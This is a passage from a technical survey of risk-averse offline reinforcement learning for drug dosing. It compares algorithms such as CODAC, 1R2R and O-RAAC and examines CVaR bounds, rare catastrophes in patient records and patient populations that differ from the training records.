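O-RAAC's policy provably must keep choosing some unrecorded doses if two conditions hold: the permitted range around some imitated dose extends beyond the recorded doses, and the policy gives every part of that range at least some minimum probability. The second condition assumes most of the conclusion, since training could in principle shrink the policy's adjustment to the imitated dose wherever it leads outside the records. Measurements on three robot datasets are better evidence. Between 2.7% and 10.8% of O-RAAC's actions were far from any recorded action, compared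 with 0.8% to 2.0% of RAMAC's.

RAMAC uses a single generative policy, mainly a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a dose through a series of small steps. Such a model can reproduce separate clusters of doses without filling the space between them. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z(s,a))\big]$$

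The first term is smallest when the policy matches the clinicians' mix of doses, and the second favours doses whose worst outcomes are estimated to be less bad. The weight η sets the balance between the two terms.

Fukazawa and colleagues bound the probability $\delta_s$ that the policy gives a patient in state $s$ a dose the clinicians never would:

$$\delta_s\le 1-\exp\!\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi)\big)$$

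Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's mix of doses is from the clinicians' and is zero when the two mixes are identical. Unfamiliar doses can then lower CVaR by at most $\delta_s/\alpha$ times the range of possible returns.

With H's range of 110 points and α = 0.1, a divergence of 0.01 allows unfamiliar doses 1% of the time and a loss of up to 11 points. A divergence of 0.1 allows them 9.5% of the time and a loss of up to 105 points. The bound is therefore informative only for a policy that almost copies the clinicians. A dose also counts as familiar if clinicians had any chance of giving it, even once in 10,000 decisions. The bound compares true CVaRs, so it doesn't cover errors in the critic. Fukazawa and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no finite-sample guarantee for neural networks or for records with partial coverage.

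RAMAC's diffusion version had the best CVaR on five of six datasets from simulated robots. On the sixth, from a hopping robot, four algorithms beat it, including O-RAAC, which had a CVaR of 375 compared with RAMAC's −167. RAMAC did worse than O-RAAC there even though it stayed closer to familiar actions, with only 0.8% of its actions far from the records, compared with 2.7% of O-RAAC's. Each CVaR figure comes from 50 test runs per algorithm, so it depends on about five bad runs.

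### 1R2R: one penalty for two kinds of uncertainty

1R2R treats outcome randomness and uncertainty from missing data as a single risk. It trains seven networks, each of which predicts a bell curve of possible next states for the patient, and keeps the best five.

To simulate a decision, the algorithm draws ten possible next states from these networks, ranks them by estimated value and continues from one of the worst. At α = 0.7, the level chosen for the HIV simulator, it picks at random from the worst seven. When the networks' predictions for an unfamiliar dose differ, the ten draws are widely spread and the worst have low estimated values, so the policy learns to avoid that dose. It also learns to avoid doses with highly variable results, for the same reason.

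Rigter and colleagues show how the two sources combine when states have one dimension. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation from outcome randomness and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation from disagreement among the networks, and suppose the value of a state changes by $K$ points per unit of the state. The value of the next state then has variance

$$K^2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2)$$

CVaR equals the mean value minus a multiple of the square root of this variance. The multiple is about 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 0.5 at α = 0.7.

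A drawback of 1R2R is that it adds the smallest penalty for missing data in the patients whose responses are hardest to predict. With $K$ = 1, α = 0.1 and $\sigma_E$ = 5, the penalty for missing data alone is 8.8 points. If the outcome is also highly random, with $\sigma_A$ = 12, the total penalty is 22.8 points, but randomness alone would produce a penalty of 21.1, so missing data adds less than 2.

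The bell curves are a more serious limitation. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as H has a CVaR of −26 at α = 0.1, close to the true −23. At α = 0.01 its CVaR is −43, although the true value is −100. Because a bell curve is symmetric, unusually good outcomes can also lower its CVaR. For example, if a dose gives +10 in 97% of patients and +120 in the rest, its bell curve has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.1. The bell curve for L has a CVaR of about 2, so L ranks higher even though every patient would do better on the other dose. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't suit problems in which outcomes fall into separate clusters.

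Rigter and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of 1R2R on the HIV simulator, which help to explain its good score there.

| Algorithm | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| RAMBO (risk-neutral) | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| CODAC | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| O-RAAC | 6.6 | 0.5 |

Removing risk aversion lowered CVaR by 12.7 points and the mean by even more. Rigter and colleagues report that training became unstable in some of these runs, and the CVaR scores had a standard deviation of 21.9 across runs. Risk aversion seems to have helped mainly by keeping training stable. RAMBO, which scored close to 1R2R, makes its learned model pessimistic but does not optimize for tail outcomes. The HIV results therefore support caution about the learned model more clearly than a CVaR objective.

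In simulated currency trading, by contrast, avoiding bad outcomes meant accepting a lower mean. 1R2R had a CVaR of 64.0 and a mean of 78.8, while RAMBO had a CVaR of 28.7 and a mean of 99.6. CODAC had a slightly higher CVaR than 1R2R, at 67.6, and a lower mean, at 74.0.

1R2R did poorly on some recordings that mixed two controllers of different quality. For a walking robot exposed to strong random forces, 1R2R had a CVaR of 10.8, compared with 60.2 for TD3BC. This may matter for dosing, because hospital records mix the habits of many clinicians.

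### CODAC: lowering every quantile

CODAC extends the CQL penalty from the mean to the whole distribution. If the algorithm stores separate quantiles for each state and dose, and measures errors by squared distance, every update gives

$$q_\tau(s,a)=q_\tau^{\text{target}}(s,a)-c(s,a),\qquad c(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Ma and colleagues prove in a lemma that the penalty moves the whole distribution down without changing its shape, because the deduction $c$ depends on the state and the dose but not on τ.

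Suppose again that 5% of patients received H and the rest received L, with μ uniform. Setting β = 1 in this formula gives the same adjustments as in the CQL example: H loses 4.5 points and L gains 0.24. H's two outcomes therefore become −104.5 and +5.5, its mean falls from 6.7 to 2.2, and its CVaR falls from −23 to −27.5.

This works well if the critic's return distribution already has the right shape. But in the earlier example of 200 patients, the ten records of H will probably contain no catastrophe. The critic would then learn that H returns +10 with certainty, and the penalty would lower this to +5.5, still with certainty.

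| Method | Score for H, no catastrophe recorded | Score for L | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (mean) | 5.5 | 5.64 | L |
| CODAC (CVaR at 0.1) | 5.5 | 0.24 | H |

Adding the tail objective has made the choice worse. L's mild bad outcomes are common enough to appear in the records and lower its score, while H appears to have no tail because its catastrophes are missing from the records. The penalty lowers H's score, but it can't restore the missing outcomes.

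The data in CODAC's own tests contained plenty of bad outcomes. In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal without crossing a circular danger zone, where each step carried a 10% chance of a 50-point penalty. The data came from a risk-neutral learner that often crossed the zone. CODAC trained for CVaR avoided the zone in all 100 test runs and had a CVaR of −14.7, against −43.4 for CQL and −64.1 for O-RAAC. It also had the best mean. The result is impressive because the policy learned safe behaviour from unsafe examples, but it had many records of the hazard to learn from.

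On the robot benchmarks, training CODAC for CVaR gave a better tail than training it for the mean on only about half the datasets. On medium-quality recordings of the walking robot, the CVaR version had a lower CVaR (902) than the mean version (1,159) or plain CQL (1,344). Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates are noisier and make training unstable. They also chose the penalty weight by testing policies in the simulator, and a hospital can't test policies on patients that way.

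### The lower bound on every quantile

CODAC's main theorem concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy. For any allowed failure probability $p_f$, it states that with probability at least $1-p_f$, at every recorded state, every dose and every level τ,

$$q_\tau^{\text{true}}\;\ge\;q_\tau^{\text{CODAC}}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\min_{s,a}\{c(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)\}$$

where

$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac{1}{\zeta}\sqrt{\frac{5|S|}{n(s,a)}\log\frac{4|S||A|}{p_f}}$$

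Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and doses, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of dose $a$ in state $s$. The constant ζ is the lowest density of the return distribution over its range, and Δ bounds the error from the finite sample.

If the deduction $c$ is at least Δ for every state and dose, the minimum is not negative and every estimated quantile is at or below the true one. Mean return and CVaR are both weighted averages of quantiles, so their estimates are also lower bounds, as is the estimated mean–CVaR objective. This improves on CQL's theorem, which covers only the mean.

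The theorem requires the penalty to lower the estimate for every dose, so Ma and colleagues suggest adding a constant to the ratio term. Their practical algorithm omits this constant and may raise the estimates for common doses, as CQL does.

Suppose there is a single state, two doses and returns that span 110 points. The density can't exceed 1/110 at every point, so 1/ζ is at least 110. With 95% confidence, Δ is at least 5.5 points for a dose with 10,000 records and at least 175 points for a dose with ten. A penalty of 175 points is larger than the whole range of returns, so the estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound but is useless.

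The theorem also rests on three assumptions:

- Every dose appears at least once in every recorded state. With hundreds of chart features, almost no state appears twice, so almost every dose has $n(s,a)=0$. Ma and colleagues suggest giving missing doses a tiny artificial probability, which prevents division by zero in the penalty. But Δ still divides by the number of records, and that number is still zero.
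- The algorithm can choose any smooth distribution for each state and dose separately. A neural network can't do this, because changing its estimate for one patient also changes its estimates for others.
- The distribution of returns is smooth, with a density of at least ζ > 0 over the whole range of possible returns.

The paper also states an upper limit on the true quantiles and concludes that the lower bound is tight. The printed limit contains $c-\Delta$, but the error bound used in the proof gives $c+\Delta$. With the printed limit, setting $c=\Delta$ everywhere would make the estimates exactly right from a finite sample, which can't be correct. This mistake doesn't affect the lower bound, but it means CODAC may be more pessimistic than the theorem suggests.

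### A catastrophe separated by a gap

Dose H violates the density assumption. Its returns are either −100 or +10, with nothing in between, so ζ = 0, Δ is infinite and no finite penalty satisfies the condition. Replacing each outcome with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points would be more realistic but would hardly help. The density in the middle of the gap would be below 10⁻²⁷, and the required penalty would exceed 10²⁵ points even with a million records.

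The bound itself can fail, as well as its proof. The true quantile of H just below the 3% level is −100. About half the time, catastrophes will make up slightly less than 3% of the records, and the estimated quantile at some level just below 3% will be +10. The penalized estimate there is too high unless the penalty is at least 110 points. More records narrow the range of levels where this happens, but they do not reduce the size of the error.

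The gap affects CVaR less because CVaR averages over many levels. If the records show catastrophes in 2.9% of patients instead of 3%, the estimated CVaR of H at α = 0.1 is −21.9 instead of −23, and a penalty of 1.1 points would correct it. For a single decision, Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula limits the error in CVaR to the range of returns divided by α, times the largest error in the cumulative probabilities. This limit holds without any assumption about density. Ma and colleagues derive their CVaR bound from their bound on every quantile, so it depends on an assumption that may be unnecessary for CVaR.

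Such a bound would still require the penalty to be at least as large as the error caused by outcomes missing from the records. If the records contain no catastrophes, the estimated CVaR of H is 10, and the error is 33 points.

### Why a valid lower bound can favour the more dangerous dose

Even when all the lower bounds are valid, the dose with the highest bound may not be the safest. A lower bound limits how bad a dose can be, but comparing bounds may not reveal which of two doses is better, because the bounds may lie at different distances from the true values.

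Suppose clinicians gave H to 95% of patients and L to 5%, and the critic has learned both distributions perfectly. With β = 5, the version of CODAC's penalty that is always positive deducts 2.5 points for H and 26.2 for L.

| Dose | True CVaR at 0.1 | CODAC's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| H | −23 | −25.5 |
| L | 0 | −26.2 |

Both bounds are correct, and a policy that maximises the bound chooses H. All the patients then receive H, which causes severe hypoglycaemia in 3% of them, although the critic has correctly learned that L never causes it.

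The chosen dose is guaranteed to have a true CVaR of at least −25.5, and no other dose has a higher guaranteed value. But the safest dose, L, can be better than the chosen dose by as much as the gap between L's true CVaR and its bound, which is 26.2 points. Choosing by the bound is reliable only when the bounds are close to the true values or about equally far below them for all doses.

CODAC is designed to make those distances unequal. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty widens the difference between CODAC's estimates for familiar and unfamiliar doses, and they present this as protection against overconfidence. Like CQL, CODAC protects patients only when the unfamiliar dose is the dangerous one.

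## Estimating a tail from few catastrophes

The fewer patients received a dose, the more likely it is that the records contain none of its catastrophes. Suppose 50 recorded patients received dose H, which causes severe hypoglycaemia in 3% of patients. The chance that none of the 50 had it is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. If none did, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is +10, while the true value is −23.

| Catastrophes among 50 patients | Probability | Estimated CVaR of H at 0.1 |
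|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | +10 |
| 1 | 34% | −12 |
| 2 | 26% | −34 |
| 3 | 13% | −56 |
| 4 or more | 6% | −78 or lower |

Each additional catastrophe lowers the estimated CVaR by 22 points but the estimated mean by only 2.2.

Fifty records without a catastrophe do not show that a dose is safe. If the true catastrophe rate were 5.8%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in fifty records, so the records rule out only higher rates at 95% confidence. At 5.8%, the CVaR of H is about −54, assuming the worst outcome scores −100. The records limit the plausible rate of catastrophes but not their severity, so if the worst outcome could score −1,000, the CVaR could be about −577.

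The same calculation applies to a new dose that is safe. If its usual outcome is +10 and the feared catastrophe is −100, its CVaR is better than dose L's only if the catastrophe affects fewer than about 0.9% of patients. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 330 records with no catastrophes.

Searching over many doses makes the problem worse. Suppose all 25 dose combinations in the sepsis grid described earlier were as dangerous as H, and each had 50 records. On average, five or six of them would have no catastrophes in their records, and a policy that maximises estimated CVaR would choose one of them.

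### How many records bear on the tail

At α = 0.1, only the five worst of 50 outcomes enter the CVaR estimate directly. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) use the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev to bound the variance of the shortfall, which is the amount by which a patient's return falls below the threshold. At the correct threshold, at most a fraction α of patients have a nonzero shortfall, so if returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the shortfall is at most α.

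Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sample average can stray when its variance is small. Applying it to the average shortfall and dividing by α, as the threshold formula requires, gives a CVaR error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of records $n$ appears only as $\alpha n$, the number of records in the tail.

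This calculation limits how far the true CVaR can lie above the estimate. A safety check needs a limit on how far it can lie below, which is harder to prove because the threshold in the estimate is chosen to fit the sample best. Wang and colleagues prove a separate inequality for this, and their final guarantee for a single decision depends on α in the same way.

With H's range of 110 points, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 186 points for 50 records, which is wider than the whole range, and about 13 points for 5,000 records. The cruder approach, which bounds the largest error in the cumulative probabilities, gives 19 points for the same 5,000 records. At α = 0.01, the formula gives 45 points and the cruder approach gives 190, so the choice of bound matters most for rare events.

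### What no online algorithm can beat

Wang and colleagues also prove a *minimax* lower bound, which applies to any algorithm on the hardest problem it could face. Their setting is online learning, where an algorithm treats $K$ patients in turn and learns from each. Its *regret* is the total amount by which the CVaR of its choices falls short of the best available. With $A$ doses and one decision per patient, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times

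$$\sqrt{\frac{AK}{\alpha}}$$

The average regret per patient therefore shrinks like $\sqrt{A/(\alpha K)}$. By this measure, learning to maximise CVaR at α = 0.1 takes about ten times as many patients as learning to maximise the mean, and at α = 0.01 it takes about 100 times as many. In problems with $S$ states and several decisions, the bound on total regret becomes $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$.

The proof uses pairs of treatments that look alike but have different tails. For example, suppose survival scores 1, death scores 0, and mortality is 10% under one treatment and 9% under the other. At α = 0.1, their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 13,500 patients per treatment to detect the one-percentage-point difference in mortality with 5% significance and 80% power.

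For a single decision, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for any distribution of returns. For courses of treatment, their general guarantee is weaker, at $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$. It improves to the optimal rate only if returns have a density bounded below by a positive constant. CODAC's theorem makes the same assumption, and dose H violates it.

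The algorithms reach these rates by giving a bonus to doses with few trials, so that they try those doses more often. An offline learner cannot choose which doses to try, so $K$ no longer measures the available information. The information about a dose depends instead on how many similar patients received it. If 5% of 1,000 similar patients received H, there are 50 records of H and five in the worst tenth, however many records the other doses have. CODAC's theorem includes a count of this kind.

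For nested CVaR, which Wang and colleagues describe as more conservative, the number of relevant patients can shrink even faster. In the earlier 24-hour example, a patient has a 10% chance of a drop each hour. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 have a drop in the first hour, ten have drops in both of the first two hours, and one has drops in all of the first three. If drops change a patient's condition, nested CVaR depends on how patients who have had several drops in a row respond to the next dose.

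### When the critic is wrong in the tail

A distributional critic can have a small error overall and a large one in the tail. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, bound the damage. Let δ now be the critic's root-mean-square error, taken over all quantile levels. The error in CVaR is then at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

Keswani and colleagues state this bound for costs, but it also holds for returns. The bound is tight when the critic is exactly right outside the tail and wrong by the same amount throughout it. The factor is about 3.2 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.01.

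A critic that predicts +10 for H at every level is right at 97% of levels and wrong by 110 points at the other 3%, so δ is about 19. The bound allows a CVaR error of up to 60 points, and the actual error is 33.

Nobody can compute δ for real patients, because that requires the true distribution. Training measures error against the recorded outcomes, and these may not include any catastrophes. Keswani and colleagues rely less on the critic by adjusting their safety penalty according to the costs of recent episodes, but an offline algorithm has no recent episodes under its own policy.

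Their bound does give a reason to limit CVaR rather than the mean. Suppose the cost limit is 25, δ is 5 and α is 0.1. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is at most about 41. If only the estimated mean is within the limit, the bound on the true CVaR is 300.

Algorithms that track the threshold separately can magnify errors in another way. A return $z$ below the threshold $b$ contributes $b-(b-z)/\alpha$ to the estimate, which at α = 0.2 equals $5z-4b$. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, explain that a threshold error is therefore multiplied before it enters the Bellman update. In the earlier threshold calculation for H, a threshold ten points too high lowered the result by 90 points.

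These errors make a dose look worse than it is and can also keep training from converging. Wu and colleagues adjusted the step sizes and the allocation of samples during training. In a Bitcoin trading task with nested CVaR, this reduced the average mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation by about 85% across 20 runs of 856,000 sampled transitions each. A small mismatch means that the estimates are consistent with one another on the available data, which may still contain too few catastrophes.

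### Why long courses make the shortage worse

Suppose a new insulin policy agrees with the clinicians on 80% of decisions, independently at each one. Over a course of 28 decisions, the chance of agreeing every time is 0.8²⁸, or about 0.2%. Of the 13,652 insulin episodes described earlier, about 26 would match the policy from start to finish, and the worst tenth would be two or three episodes. With 90% agreement about 714 episodes would match, and with 50% agreement almost certainly none would. This shortage of matching episodes also limits how well researchers can evaluate a finished policy from old records.

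The Bellman equation reduces the need for complete matches by joining steps from different patients. For example, it can join one patient's glucose response in the morning to another patient's afternoon response from a similar state. This works for the tail only if the recorded state contains everything that links one step to the next.

In the 24-hour example, drops were independent and the static CVaR was about −5.2. Suppose instead that 10% of patients are fragile and have a drop every hour, while the others never do. If the recorded state omits both fragility and earlier drops, the hourly data look the same in both cases. A critic that joins single steps then gives −5.2 for both, although the true CVaR in the second is −24. Complete courses would reveal the difference, but those records run out first.

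### Stretching the data

A common way to handle rare events is to repeat them in the training data. Suppose 1,000 records of H contain 30 catastrophes, and a program adds four copies of each. The catastrophes then make up 150 of 1,120 records, or 13%, and the estimated CVaR falls from −23 to −100. Giving every catastrophe record, original or copy, a fifth of the usual weight corrects the bias. Training may then be steadier, since each batch is likely to contain some catastrophes. But there are still only 30 patients to learn from, and copying doesn't improve the estimate for a dose whose records contain no catastrophe.

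Extreme-value methods extrapolate from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution* with scale σ and shape ξ. A larger ξ makes very large losses more likely. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, a tenth of patients lose more than that, and σ is 5. The worst 1% then lose an average of 26.5 points if ξ = 0 and 63 points if ξ = 0.5.

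The data may not determine ξ well enough. With 50 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14 when ξ is near zero. Even if σ is known exactly, values of ξ within two standard errors of zero (−0.28 to 0.28) put the average loss in the worst 1% anywhere from about 21 to 39 points.

Extrapolation suits outcomes that worsen gradually, such as a patient's lowest glucose reading. Readings of 75 and 65 mg/dL help somewhat in estimating the chance of a reading of 45. Extrapolation fails for H, because its ordinary outcomes of +10 provide no information about the chance of −100. It also assumes that catastrophes are larger versions of ordinary bad outcomes. If slightly too much insulin causes the mild lows and missed meals cause the severe ones, data on mild lows help little in estimating the chance of a severe one.

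Pooling similar patients increases the sample size. If ten groups of 50 patients received a dose and nobody had a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate falls from 5.8% for a single group to 0.6% for all 500 patients, and the CVaR calculated from that limit rises from −54 to about +3. This is valid only if every group has the same rate. If one group has a 30% rate and the other nine have none, the pooled rate is 3% and every group appears to have a CVaR of −23, when the true values are −100 in the vulnerable group and +10 in the others. A neural network pools patients automatically, without anyone choosing the groups.

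Pharmacology can supply information that the records lack, such as that more insulin should not make hypoglycaemia less likely in the same patient. If 500 patients received a higher dose without a catastrophe, the 0.6% upper limit on the risk at that dose could also apply to a lower dose with only 50 records. But clinicians may have reserved the higher dose for patients who respond weakly to insulin, and those 500 records would then be weak evidence about patients who respond strongly.

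A Bayesian analysis expresses such knowledge as a *prior*, an estimate made before seeing the data. When the data contain no catastrophes, the prior largely determines the answer. A prior equivalent to seeing three catastrophes in 100 patients, combined with 50 clean records, gives an estimated rate of 2% and a CVaR of −12. With the same records, a prior equivalent to one catastrophe in 1,000 patients gives a rate of about 0.1% and a CVaR of +9. Reporting both results would show clinicians how much the safety estimate depends on the prior.

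### Confidence intervals in a glucose simulator

An algorithm can at least report how uncertain its tail estimate is. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) gives finite-sample error guarantees for the estimated quantiles of a fixed policy's return, and confidence intervals that become valid as the sample grows. In *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) extend this to data that arrive one step at a time and test their methods on a model of diabetes.

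The model was built from simulated patients in Simglucose, a diabetes simulator. It has 15 states, which summarise glucose, its trend, insulin, carbohydrates and the time of day, and each step lasts an hour. The task was to estimate the 5% quantile of the return, which ranges from 0 to 10, starting from severe hypoglycaemia, defined here as glucose below 54 mg/dL. A simulated patient is in that state only 0.55% of the time.

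Cheng and Zhang compared three kinds of interval. *Batch means*, an existing method, estimates the uncertainty from blocks of successive updates. *Random scaling* bases its interval on how much the running average moved during training. The *histogram* method keeps every set of quantiles that the data do not strongly contradict, and its guarantee holds however often researchers check the results. Each figure below comes from 1,000 repetitions of 500,000 rounds. Coverage is the percentage of repetitions in which the interval contained the correct value, and the target is 95%.

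| Sampling | Random scaling: coverage (length) | Batch means: coverage (length) | Histogram: coverage (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state in every round | 95.0% (0.007) | 87.9% (0.004) | 100% (0.019) |
| One continuous course | 98.2% (1.134) | 23.9% (0.250) | 100% (0.276) |

The continuous course is the more realistic case, lasting 57 simulated years, with the patient in severe hypoglycaemia for about 2,750 hours. Even with that much data, the batch-means interval missed the correct value about three times in four. Random scaling reached its target coverage, but only with an interval more than 160 times as wide as when every state was sampled in every round. After the first 50,000 hours, coverage was 84.3% for random scaling and 2.5% for batch means. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the starting estimates keep their influence longer when visits to severe hypoglycaemia are infrequent.

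The histogram method looks by far the best for safety, but its guarantee is limited. The experiment checks its intervals against the 5% quantile of an approximation that represents the return with ten evenly spaced quantiles. As noted earlier, a critic of that kind misses H's catastrophes, so a valid interval around its lowest quantile could shrink towards +10 and never include −100. The theory also assumes that rewards vary smoothly, that the data come from the policy under study and that the states fit in a small table, none of which is true of hospital records. Cheng and Zhang leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

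Some methods also give intervals for CVaR itself. For returns computed from Belgian electricity prices, the histogram method gave an interval of 5.31 to 5.40 for CVaR at level 0.1 after 175,391 observed transitions, while random scaling gave 4.98 to 5.51.

### Blindness to success

Policy-gradient methods for CVaR train only on the worst outcomes. They run a batch of episodes with the current policy, keep the fraction α with the lowest returns, and change the policy to make the actions in those episodes less likely. At α = 0.05, a batch of 400 episodes leaves 20 to learn from.

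Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that discarding the other 380 can stop learning altogether, a problem they named *blindness to success*. In their test, a simulated agent crosses a maze to a target worth 16 points and loses a point per step. A short path passes a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes 32 points on average. A longer path avoids the zone and has a better CVaR, though its mean is worse.

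During training, the standard CVaR method took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch. Those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, but wandered and scored −32 each time.

Identical bad returns remove the learning signal. The method adjusts each action in proportion to how far its episode's return lies below the cut-off, and when the whole tail has one value, that distance is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this a *tail barrier*. If the lowest fraction β of returns are identical and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within $m$ training steps, with $N$ episodes per batch, is at most

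$$m\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escape in a million steps is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower it further.

When mortality exceeds α, a reward based only on whether the patient survives creates such a barrier, and the method learns nothing from the treatments that kept the other patients alive.

### Learning from good outcomes without losing caution

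Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. *Soft risk* starts training at α = 1, where every episode counts, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. A *cross-entropy sampler* learns which conditions produce bad returns and generates more episodes under them, with weights that correct for the oversampling. In the maze, training with the sampler alone still missed the long path, and soft risk alone learned the short path because early training was not cautious enough. Combining them produced a policy that took the long path. In a driving simulation at α = 0.01, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines.

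The sampler needs some control over the conditions, such as how often a guard appears. Researchers have that control in a simulator, but a hospital can't increase how often patients react badly to insulin. Soft risk needs no such control and could work with fixed records, though it was the part that led the agent to take the dangerous path when used alone.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but treat any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the value-at-risk of the best policy. This value is unknown until training has found that policy, so their algorithm uses a running estimate based on the current policy, with a minimum cap to keep the learning signal from vanishing.

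Doses H and L show how this can fail. With a cap of 6, H averages 2.8 and L averages 5.4, so training favours L, which has the better CVaR. With a cap of 10, H averages 6.7 and L still averages 5.4, so training favours H. A policy that gives H to more than about 93% of patients has a value-at-risk of +10 at α = 0.1. If training starts from such a policy and the cap follows the current policy, training will settle on H. Mead and colleagues nevertheless report consistently better results than the baselines in simulated tests, including a betting game and driving routes.

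Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[q_u(Z)\big]$$

where $u$ is a random level between 0 and α and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Both terms equal CVaR, so the objective stays the same. But quantiles have a Bellman equation of their own, which learns from every episode, and the second term therefore provides a signal where the first has none. Luo and Delage report that this learns from fewer episodes than the standard method and consistently outperforms other approaches in simulated tests.

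In all these experiments, the algorithm could generate new episodes. Offline algorithms such as O-RAAC and CODAC avoid part of the problem because their critics learn from every record, good or bad. Greenberg and colleagues argue that similar limits apply to distributional methods. Even with a perfect critic, two doses whose mortality exceeds α would still tie, as described earlier.

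## When patients respond differently from those in the records

Even a perfect estimate of the tail describes only the patients in the records. A hospital that adopts the policy will treat other people, perhaps years later and in another city. Four kinds of change can make a dose that is common in the records more dangerous for these new patients.

### Case mix, physiology, practice and measurement

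A hospital's *case mix* is the mix of patients it treats. If the case mix shifts towards sicker patients who respond as similar patients in the records did, the hospital's average results change, but the right dose for each patient stays the same. Doses can be matched to patients in this way only if the charts record the traits that affect how patients respond. Suppose 10% of the recorded patients had failing kidneys, which clear insulin slowly, and nobody charted kidney function. If dose H causes severe hypoglycaemia in 30% of these patients and in nobody else, the risk estimated from the records is 3% for every patient, but the actual risk on a ward where all patients have failing kidneys is 30%.

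Physiology can also change within one patient. If someone's kidneys fail on day three, the drip rate that was right on day two becomes too high. If the chart doesn't show the failure, the same recorded state and dose lead to a different response, which is a dynamics shift in the strict sense.

*Clinical practice* includes everything else that staff do. If nurses at the first hospital gave sugar at the earliest sign of low glucose, its records make insulin look safer than it would be on a ward that checks patients less often.

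The way glucose is measured changes how the same patient appears in the chart. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (Deng, Arao and colleagues, 2026), a study of insulin pumps, counted readings below 80 mg/dL as low because continuous glucose monitors overestimate glucose. A policy trained on laboratory values would not correct for this and would give too much insulin.

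Conservative value learning does not directly correct for any of these changes, because a dose that was common among similar recorded patients keeps its estimated value no matter how differently the new patients respond.

### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR does offer some protection because, as mentioned earlier, it equals the lowest mean return possible if no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives this *dual form* for returns:

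$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{p'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p'}[Z]\;:\;0\le p'(\omega)\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,p(\omega)\ \text{for every outcome }\omega\Big\}$$

Here $p(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ among the recorded patients and $p'(\omega)$ is its probability among the new ones.

For dose H at α = 0.1, the worst permitted change raises the rate of catastrophes tenfold, from 3% to 30%. The mean return is then 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23, which equals the CVaR of H in the original records. For dose L, the worst permitted change gives every patient the poorer outcome, a return of 0, which is also L's CVaR.

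The kidney ward is this worst case. Its patients made up a tenth of the records, and their mean return on H is −23. More generally, any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the recorded patients has a mean return no lower than the CVaR. This bound holds even if nobody knows which group is vulnerable or has recorded what makes it so. That seems the best reason to use CVaR when a policy moves to a new hospital, since a designer can rarely list every way its patients might differ.

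The margin is much smaller for the mean return. H has the better mean in the records, but it loses that advantage over L if its catastrophe rate rises from 3% to 4.2%.

### Where the protection ends

If half the patients on H have a catastrophe, the mean return is −45, well below the bound of −23. A rise from 3% to 50% is a factor of almost 17, and α = 0.1 covers only a factor of ten. The risk in a small group can easily exceed the overall risk by more than that. If the patients with failing kidneys had made up 5% of the records instead of 10%, a 60% risk among them would also have appeared as a 3% risk for everyone. A ward of such patients would have a mean return of −56.

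Lowering α to 0.05 would cover that ward, but fewer records would then determine the estimate.

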